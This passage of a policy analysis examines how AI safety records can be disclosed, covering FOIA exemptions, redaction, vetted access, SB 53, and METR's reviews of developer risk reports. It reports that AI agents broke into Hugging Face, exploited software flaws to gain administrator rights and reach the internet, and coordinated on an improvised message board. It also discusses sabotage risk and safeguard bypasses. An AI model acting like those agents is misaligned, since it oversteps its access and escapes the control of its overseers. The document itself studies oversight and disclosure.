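Internal deliberation is the weakest of these grounds for withholding a finished document. The privilege protects discussion that comes before a decision, and the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that Exemption 5 does not cover the final rules an agency applies. Officials have called the framework "evolving", so the government could argue that it is still a draft. But it was complete enough for a White House official to say that the agencies had met their deadline. If they have been reviewing models under it since August, later revisions would not make the July 31 version a draft.

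The presidential privilege is harder to overcome because it can protect final documents. An agency can withhold a document in its files if it would reveal the president's own communications. Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, therefore oversimplified when he told The Daily Signal that the Cyber Director's office and the other agencies have no executive privilege. He would have a stronger argument that operating rules are not presidential communications. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development that had gone out widely to agencies. She objected to what amounted to government by secret law. The Cyber Director's framework has circulated even more widely, reaching companies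 outside the government.

Exemption 3 adds little to the case for withholding the framework. The 2015 cyber-sharing law protects threat information that companies share, whereas the government wrote the framework for companies. The law could cover a sentence that repeats a company's warning about a particular vulnerability, but it is an odd basis for withholding all seven pages.

### Whose information the partner list is

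The government also relies on Exemption 4 for the partner messages. It says that the partners' names are "derived from" confidential customer lists that the companies submitted for national security purposes. If someone had requested a customer list that a developer had sent to CAISI, this would be the same strong argument that protects part D of the example report.

The messages are different because they record a government decision. A developer proposes customers, and officials clear some of them and message the developer to say which ones. Protect Democracy could therefore cite the Second Circuit's *Bloomberg* ruling, which held that Exemption 4 didn't cover the Federal Reserve's loan details because the Federal Reserve had created them by approving the loans. Similarly, a developer knows who its customers are, but only the government could decide that a particular bank or power company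 should have an unreleased model before its competitors.

The government replies that the two facts can't be separated, because anyone who learned that officials had cleared a hospital chain to use OpenAI's new model would also learn that the chain is OpenAI's customer. This argument is stronger than the Federal Reserve's argument about its loans, and the Second Circuit's decision is persuasive but not binding in Washington, D.C. The court might also ask how private these relationships are. Companies often announce their large customers, and a customer might well publicize its early access. If a partner has already publicized its access with the developer's agreement, the developer would find it hard to claim that it keeps the partner's name confidential.

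The public has the strongest reason to see these names. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that without them nobody can tell whether officials chose partners on merit or through favouritism, and its request letter cites reporting that Trump has taken a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes. Officials applying the British commercial exemption would have to weigh that concern, but an American judge could not weigh it after deciding that the names were confidential commercial information.

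### Whether any of the 60 pages can come out

The government's claim that it cannot reasonably separate any passage for release is the easiest part of its case to doubt. A seven-page framework almost certainly has a heading, a statement that participation is voluntary and an explanation of how developers can get in touch. The order itself already makes some of this public. If the framework quotes a classified threshold, officials can black out the number and release the rest of the sentence.

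The 28 messages could be separable in the same way. Officials could remove the partners' names and release the dates, the senders, the standard wording and the conditions for access. The number of partners on each list would show whether officials had cleared a few organisations or hundreds. The government could object that this number, or the name of the developer receiving the message, would itself be revealing, but it would have to justify that objection for each message or type of message.

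A judge could read all 60 pages in an hour or two, and the contrast between a seven-page document and a complete refusal may be a good reason to do so. If the case gets that far, a partial release of the framework is most likely. The draft order would stay secret, and the partners' names probably would too, but the conditions in the messages might not.

### What the case means for developers' safety records

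Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, but for none of the records in the example report. It stressed in its complaint that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also sent its Commerce request to the export-control bureau rather than to NIST, the agency that runs CAISI. Even if it won everything it asked for, it would therefore get no test results from CAISI or from any company.

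Test results would remain difficult to get. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but he did not say what the reviewers found. A score on the government's own benchmark would be even harder to get than the developer's report, because the order lets officials classify the process behind the score. Only the commercial exemption would normally apply to a request for part A of the example report, which covers the developer's own tests.

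A ruling could still affect requests for safety records, mostly through the government's phrase "derived from". If a court accepts that a government decision counts as a company's confidential information because it was based on the company's list, CAISI could make the same claim about its own findings, which are based on a model the company supplied. If the court instead holds that the approval is information officials created, a requester could cite that ruling when seeking a CAISI finding that a model crossed a danger threshold. The Exemption 3 claim also matters, because if a court let the 2015 law cover a general framework, officials could more easily use it to withhold whole safety reports.

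The framework would help anyone planning such a request. It may specify which evaluations developers hand over, who keeps them, and what confidentiality the government promises. A requester who knew this could ask the right office for a named record and check whether a company had received the assurance of privacy it claimed.

So far the public has learned more about dangerous behaviour from the companies than from the review. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. According to the complaint, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy cites the episode to argue that the government's secrecy slows safety work, since evaluators can't tell whether the federal review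 tests for this kind of failure. But OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company, so its choice to publish is weak evidence that it would volunteer a finding like part A, which nobody outside the company and the government would know existed.

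## Ways to disclose safety records while protecting secrets and security

An official who can't publish all of a safety record can release part of it, release it later, or show it to a small group of readers. The best choice for each passage depends mainly on whether secrecy protects the developer from competitors or protects other people from attackers.

### Competitors and attackers

Limiting who may read a passage in a safety record protects business secrets better than it protects the public from dangerous instructions. A competitor could use a developer's test methods or customer list to win business, but keeping the passage away from other AI companies prevents most of the developer's loss, even if several hundred academics read it. Anyone could use dangerous instructions to carry out an attack, and the victims would usually have no connection to the developer. A single careless reader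 can make the limits ineffective by posting a working method of attack online.

Business secrets also tend to lose their value. The release date in part D of the example report is worthless to a rival after launch, and a customer list becomes outdated as contracts end. Test methods stay valuable longer, but rivals usually work out something similar eventually. Instructions for making a toxin, by contrast, will probably work as well in twenty years as they do now. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information reflects this difference. Most historically valuable records are declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies may withhold information that would help someone develop, produce or use a weapon of mass destruction. They may withhold key design concepts for these weapons even after 50 years.

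A weakness in a model's safeguards, like the one in part C, is harder to classify. It stops being dangerous when the developer fixes it, unless the same attack works on other companies' models or on models that people have already downloaded, which nobody can recall and repair.

### Redaction

Officials usually segregate exempt passages by blacking them out, and the requester may publish the rest. The agency checks its own redactions, and a judge can compare the redacted record with the original if the requester sues.

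The most common failure in redaction is removing too much, but redaction can also leave the hidden text readable. In June 2023, during the US government's lawsuit over Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision, the court released a scanned Sony document with figures blacked out in marker. Readers could still make out what two of Sony's biggest games had cost to develop.

Even a careful redaction can mislead. Suppose a page of the example report states that the model refused nearly all dangerous requests, and the next sentence describes how testers got around the refusals. If an official blacks out only the second sentence, the public will read only that the safeguards worked. The official should replace the cut with a note, such as "a method of getting past the safeguards, one sentence", so that the remaining text doesn't mislead.

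### Summaries and aggregate figures

A summary can convey a record's finding without the surrounding details, but its author chooses what to include, and readers can't check that choice against the original. The US FOIA doesn't require agencies to write summaries, because it covers only existing records. In Britain, a requester can ask for a digest or summary, and the authority must provide one if that is reasonably practicable.

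Aggregate figures conceal each company's record only if they cover enough companies. If a regulator publishes the total number of incidents at three developers, any two of them can share their own figures and subtract to find the third's. California's yearly incident report, which will cover only a handful of developers, could avoid this problem by describing the kinds of failure without counting them. That would also be more useful to other developers.

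### Delayed release

Software companies have long delayed publishing the details of security flaws until the flaws are fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker meets the deadline, users normally get another 30 days to install the fix. Since 2025 the team has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, which alerts the public without telling attackers much.

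OpenAI did something similar in 2026. Its AI agents had exploited a new flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages, to gain administrator rights. OpenAI says it told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw on July 6, and it described how the flaw worked in a public report on August 26. The delay protected JFrog's other customers, but on July 8 agents began using a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

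Delaying disclosure until a weakness is fixed is harder to manage for a model's safeguards than for ordinary software. A programmer can usually show that a software flaw is gone, but retraining a model may only make a method of getting past its safeguards work less often. Someone other than the developer should therefore confirm the fix, such as outside testers who try the old method and close variations of it. There should also be a final deadline, or a developer that never fixes the weakness will never have to disclose it. FOIA has no such timetable, so a requester who loses because a weakness is still open has to keep requesting the records.

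### Access for selected readers

The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers study the internal data of very large online platforms. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can secure the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If a platform believes that sharing the data would endanger its security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, and it must propose another way to provide the data. The system began in October 2025.

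This approach suits the test methods in part B, because specialists could judge whether the tests were sound without revealing the methods to rivals. But it excludes most journalists, and the researchers can study only the risks that the law names. The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no similar right, although the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

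**Supervised reading rooms.** Visitors to a reading room can see the original document but can't take a copy. In 2016, companies that sell the weedkiller glyphosate opened one in Brussels where people could read unpublished safety studies on screen. But a scientist who wants to check a statistical result needs data they can analyze on a computer. The host also sets the opening hours and usually chooses the documents. A reading room would work better for the prose in part A than for thousands of test results.

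**Court protective orders.** In an ordinary American lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over trade secrets on the condition that only certain people see them. The strictest orders allow the opposing party's lawyers and outside experts to see them, but not the party itself. For software, lawyers often agree that experts will read the code on a computer with no network connection. The opposing lawyers, who can read the unredacted text and have a reason to object, can ask the judge to lift a restriction that goes too far.

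Someone injured by an AI model could probably obtain the example report this way. SB 53's exemption for incident reports applies only to public-records requests, so it wouldn't by itself stop a judge from ordering a developer to produce its own copy. But the public might learn nothing, especially if the case settles. Documents under protective orders can also leak. In 2006 an expert witness in lawsuits over Eli Lilly's drug Zyprexa gave confidential company documents to a lawyer in another case, who passed them to *The New York Times*.

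A judge can't use the same compromise in a FOIA case. The Supreme Court explained in *National Archives v. Favish* (2004) that information released under FOIA belongs to the general public and that the Act provides no way to let only the requester see it. An agency therefore needs a separate legal power to show part B to researchers but not to rivals.

### Morten's case for controlled disclosure

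Christopher Morten, an American law professor, argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) that US agencies have more power to disclose company information than they use. Agencies hold large amounts of this information about drugs, chemicals and other products, and they often treat trade secrecy as a reason to share almost none of it. Morten argues that trade secret law mainly protects companies from people who would exploit their secrets commercially, and that an agency can often prevent this by choosing who receives the information and what they may do with it. In an earlier article, Morten and Amy Kapczynski proposed that the Food and Drug Administration share confidential drug data with researchers under binding agreements.

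For part B, this would mean that CAISI gives the prompts to university researchers who agree not to pass them on or use them to build a competing product. The researchers could publish their conclusions about the tests. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule keeping pesticide data from multinational competitors is a partial precedent, since it also depends on who the reader is.

The main legal objection is that, under *Chrysler v. Brown*, an agency needs authority from Congress to release trade secrets. Morten reads agencies' existing powers broadly, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. The argument is also weaker for CAISI than for the drug regulator, because CAISI has no general power to regulate the companies whose models it tests.

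Companies can also object that an agreement only allows punishment after a leak, when the secret is already out. This is a serious problem in AI, where academics often consult for developers or go to work for them. A researcher who has read one company's prompts can't forget them when they join another. Excluding people with current industry ties would reduce the risk, but it would also exclude many of the people best able to judge the tests.

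People who favour openness object instead that if only approved readers see the evidence, everyone else has to trust them, and an agency might approve the readers least likely to embarrass it. Controlled disclosure should therefore add to public release, not replace it. Part A should go to everyone, and part B is a good candidate for Morten's approach. His argument does little to support sharing an unfixed weakness like part C this way, because a contract with a professor won't deter a spy who has broken into the professor's computer.

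### California's rule for published documents

SB 53 lets developers themselves redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports that they must publish. A redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. PRIA's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the law, lists both duties.

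The list of grounds is narrower than FOIA's commercial exemption because it omits confidential commercial information that isn't a trade secret. So a developer couldn't properly cut the finding in part A from a transparency report merely because it would worry customers.

The rule is less clear about third parties' secrets. Martinez (2025) points out that it covers only the developer's own trade secrets, while the published documents may contain information that the developer has promised an evaluator or supplier to keep private. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that a law compels, but some disclosures under SB 53 are optional. A developer could argue that another law required it to remove a third party's secret, though it is uncertain how much the developer could remove on that basis.

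Nobody outside the company routinely checks the redactions, since the Act doesn't require developers to send the unredacted text to the state. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to PRIA, but would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction. The five-year copy is more useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators or a judge could compare it with the public version.

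### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Some developers voluntarily let outsiders check their redactions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, the company publishes regular risk reports and discloses each redaction. Its grounds for redaction are broader than SB 53's because they include confidential business information generally and the list is open-ended. Outside reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version and judge whether the stated reasons for the redactions are right, whether the redactions balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether the redactions affect any disagreement with the report.

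Anthropic must get a full outside review of a report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of this approach. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It gave METR both the full and redacted versions of its report. The redactions covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one another, and METR considered them reasonable. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and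 made no changes.

METR's questions mattered more than its opinion of the cuts. Anthropic initially told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have made the reasoning a less honest guide to what the model was doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the public version could not have asked the question. METR still depended heavily on Anthropic. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models, and it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

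The next report, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, gives two reasons for its redactions. Some text would increase the risk of misuse, and some would reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". With the second reason, the company in effect applied a public-interest test to its own secrets.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the label on the fifth, "public safety", should also have mentioned the company's operational security. It concluded that publishing the redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving public understanding, but that part of one could be published with little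 harm. In a document required by SB 53, the mislabelled redaction might have been harder to justify, unless the passage counted as a trade secret.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic had the same veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions. A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, so an unaltered review is only modest evidence of independence.

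METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the cuts and listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information and avoiding "a road map for others to go faster".

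A developer could object that disclosing a technique would both help a rival's business and hasten the development of dangerous models. This objection is reasonable, but it could apply to almost any valuable technique, so a reviewer should ask whether a less exact version would be safe to disclose. For example, a range or a direction of change could support a conclusion without revealing the method behind it.

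Even with those cuts, the reviewers told the public things that Anthropic's report had not made clear. According to KSL, METR found that the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That is very close to a finding like part A, and it reached the public without a FOIA request.

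A reviewer's statement about redactions may cover every cut or only the important ones, so readers need to check which. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from several companies, mentioned a redaction only if METR considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Other supporting details were removed without a note.

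The terms have since improved at Anthropic. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of, for example, customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. These limits are much better than a right to remove anything non-public. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, and California's law does not require other developers to do the same.

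### The reports on the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to unusually detailed public reports. Hugging Face released its own account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's technical report and a 91-page analysis by the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI controlled its own report. It drew on advice from the security company CrowdStrike and on the METR and Redwood work, but METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. In the report, OpenAI admits that early signals could have prompted a faster response. The report also describes a June 27 alert, after which OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

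Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Hugging Face published lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's longer report contained almost no such technical material. OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents and the alarming examples of their messages to one another that its staff had already shown at a conference. Security concerns can hardly explain withholding messages that were already public.

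For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke to nine researchers and studied a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The team could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly.

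OpenAI also chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a larger one, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. METR checked a random sample of messages against the transcripts and estimated that it had more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A reviewer who sees only the files a company picks can't judge what is missing, so a check like this should be routine.

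Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the team relied on AI agents to read them. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors, and the team could not rule out that they had been deceptive. A reading room that allowed only pen and paper would have been almost useless for records on this scale, but a company that supplies an AI system to read them gains another way to influence the result, even unintentionally.

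OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It removed some figures and part of one agent's name to protect intellectual property. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the team's private report had more than a hundred. The team paraphrased other quotations and marked them as paraphrases. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

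The agreed scope left out some questions a regulator would ask, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR's candour is reassuring, but its admission also shows why a company's invitation is a weaker basis for an investigation than a legal duty to cooperate.

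### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

OpenAI's limit of thirty quotations makes most sense if each quotation was harmless but a large collection would have helped rivals copy how its models reason. American courts have accepted similar arguments about national security. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court recognised that a foreign intelligence service could combine apparently trivial details to discover something important. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory.

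Separate releases of the same safety record can together reveal what each one withholds. Suppose CAISI and a Canadian institution both hold the example report. CAISI blacks out the type of safeguard that failed but leaves in the test date, and the Canadian institution blacks out the date but leaves in the type of safeguard. A reader who compares the copies learns both. Because both governments will probably consult the developer, it may be the only party that notices. Its objection should therefore identify earlier releases as well as the passages it wants withheld.

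The mosaic argument is easy to abuse because almost any fact might help reveal a secret when combined with others. In a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, David Pozen criticised courts for accepting it without enough scrutiny. An agency should have to say which pieces would combine and what they would reveal, if necessary only to the judge, because otherwise its claim is a guess. AI systems that can search thousands of documents make the risk more realistic than it was in 1985, but they also let an agency test for it. The agency can give a system the proposed release and everything already public, then ask it to work out the missing passages.

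### The example report with its redactions

Suppose that shortly before launch, an official must decide what to release from the example report, and the law lets the official consider only the harm that releasing each passage would do. The danger threshold concerns help with making a biological weapon.

| Passage | Decision | Reason for any cut | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the threshold, the finding and the test conditions | Release | None | Not needed |
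| A: scores for each step towards a weapon | Withhold | They would show an attacker where the model helps most | No fixed date |
| B: general account of the tests | Release | None | Not needed |
| B: prompts from published papers | Release, with their sources | None | Not needed |
| B: the developer's own prompts, if harmless | Vetted researchers only | Rivals could copy them, and developers could train models to pass them | When the developer retires the test |
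| B: prompts that would instruct an attacker | Withhold | They would help an attacker even without the model | No fixed date |
| C: the existence of a weakness and the date the developer found it | Release | None | Not needed |
| C: how the weakness works | Withhold | Attackers could use it | When outside testers confirm the fix, or at a set deadline |
| D: customers | Withhold | Rivals could approach them | When the developer or the customer announces the deal |
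| D: release date | Withhold | Rivals could time their own launches around it | At launch |

The public version of part A might then read:

> The model crossed our threshold for help with biological weapons. Testers switched off its safeguards and gave it 50 attempts at each task. [Scores for each step: one table, withheld because it would help an attacker.] With the safeguards on, the model refused most requests, but testers found a way past them. [Method: see part C, withheld until we have fixed the weakness.]

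The last sentence belongs in the release even though it is bad for the developer and mentions an unfixed weakness. Without it, readers would think the safeguards had solved the problem. An attacker learns very little from it, because most attackers assume a new model has some weakness.

The official should also check the parts of the document that don't seem secret. If the table of contents lists a chapter of part B called "Requests translated into rare languages", and the public version of part C gives a page number in that chapter, a reader could guess how the weakness works. The official should black out the heading and the page number until the weakness is fixed, then release them with its description. References to customers need similar care, because a phrase like "a hospital chain with sites in three states" may identify a customer without naming it.
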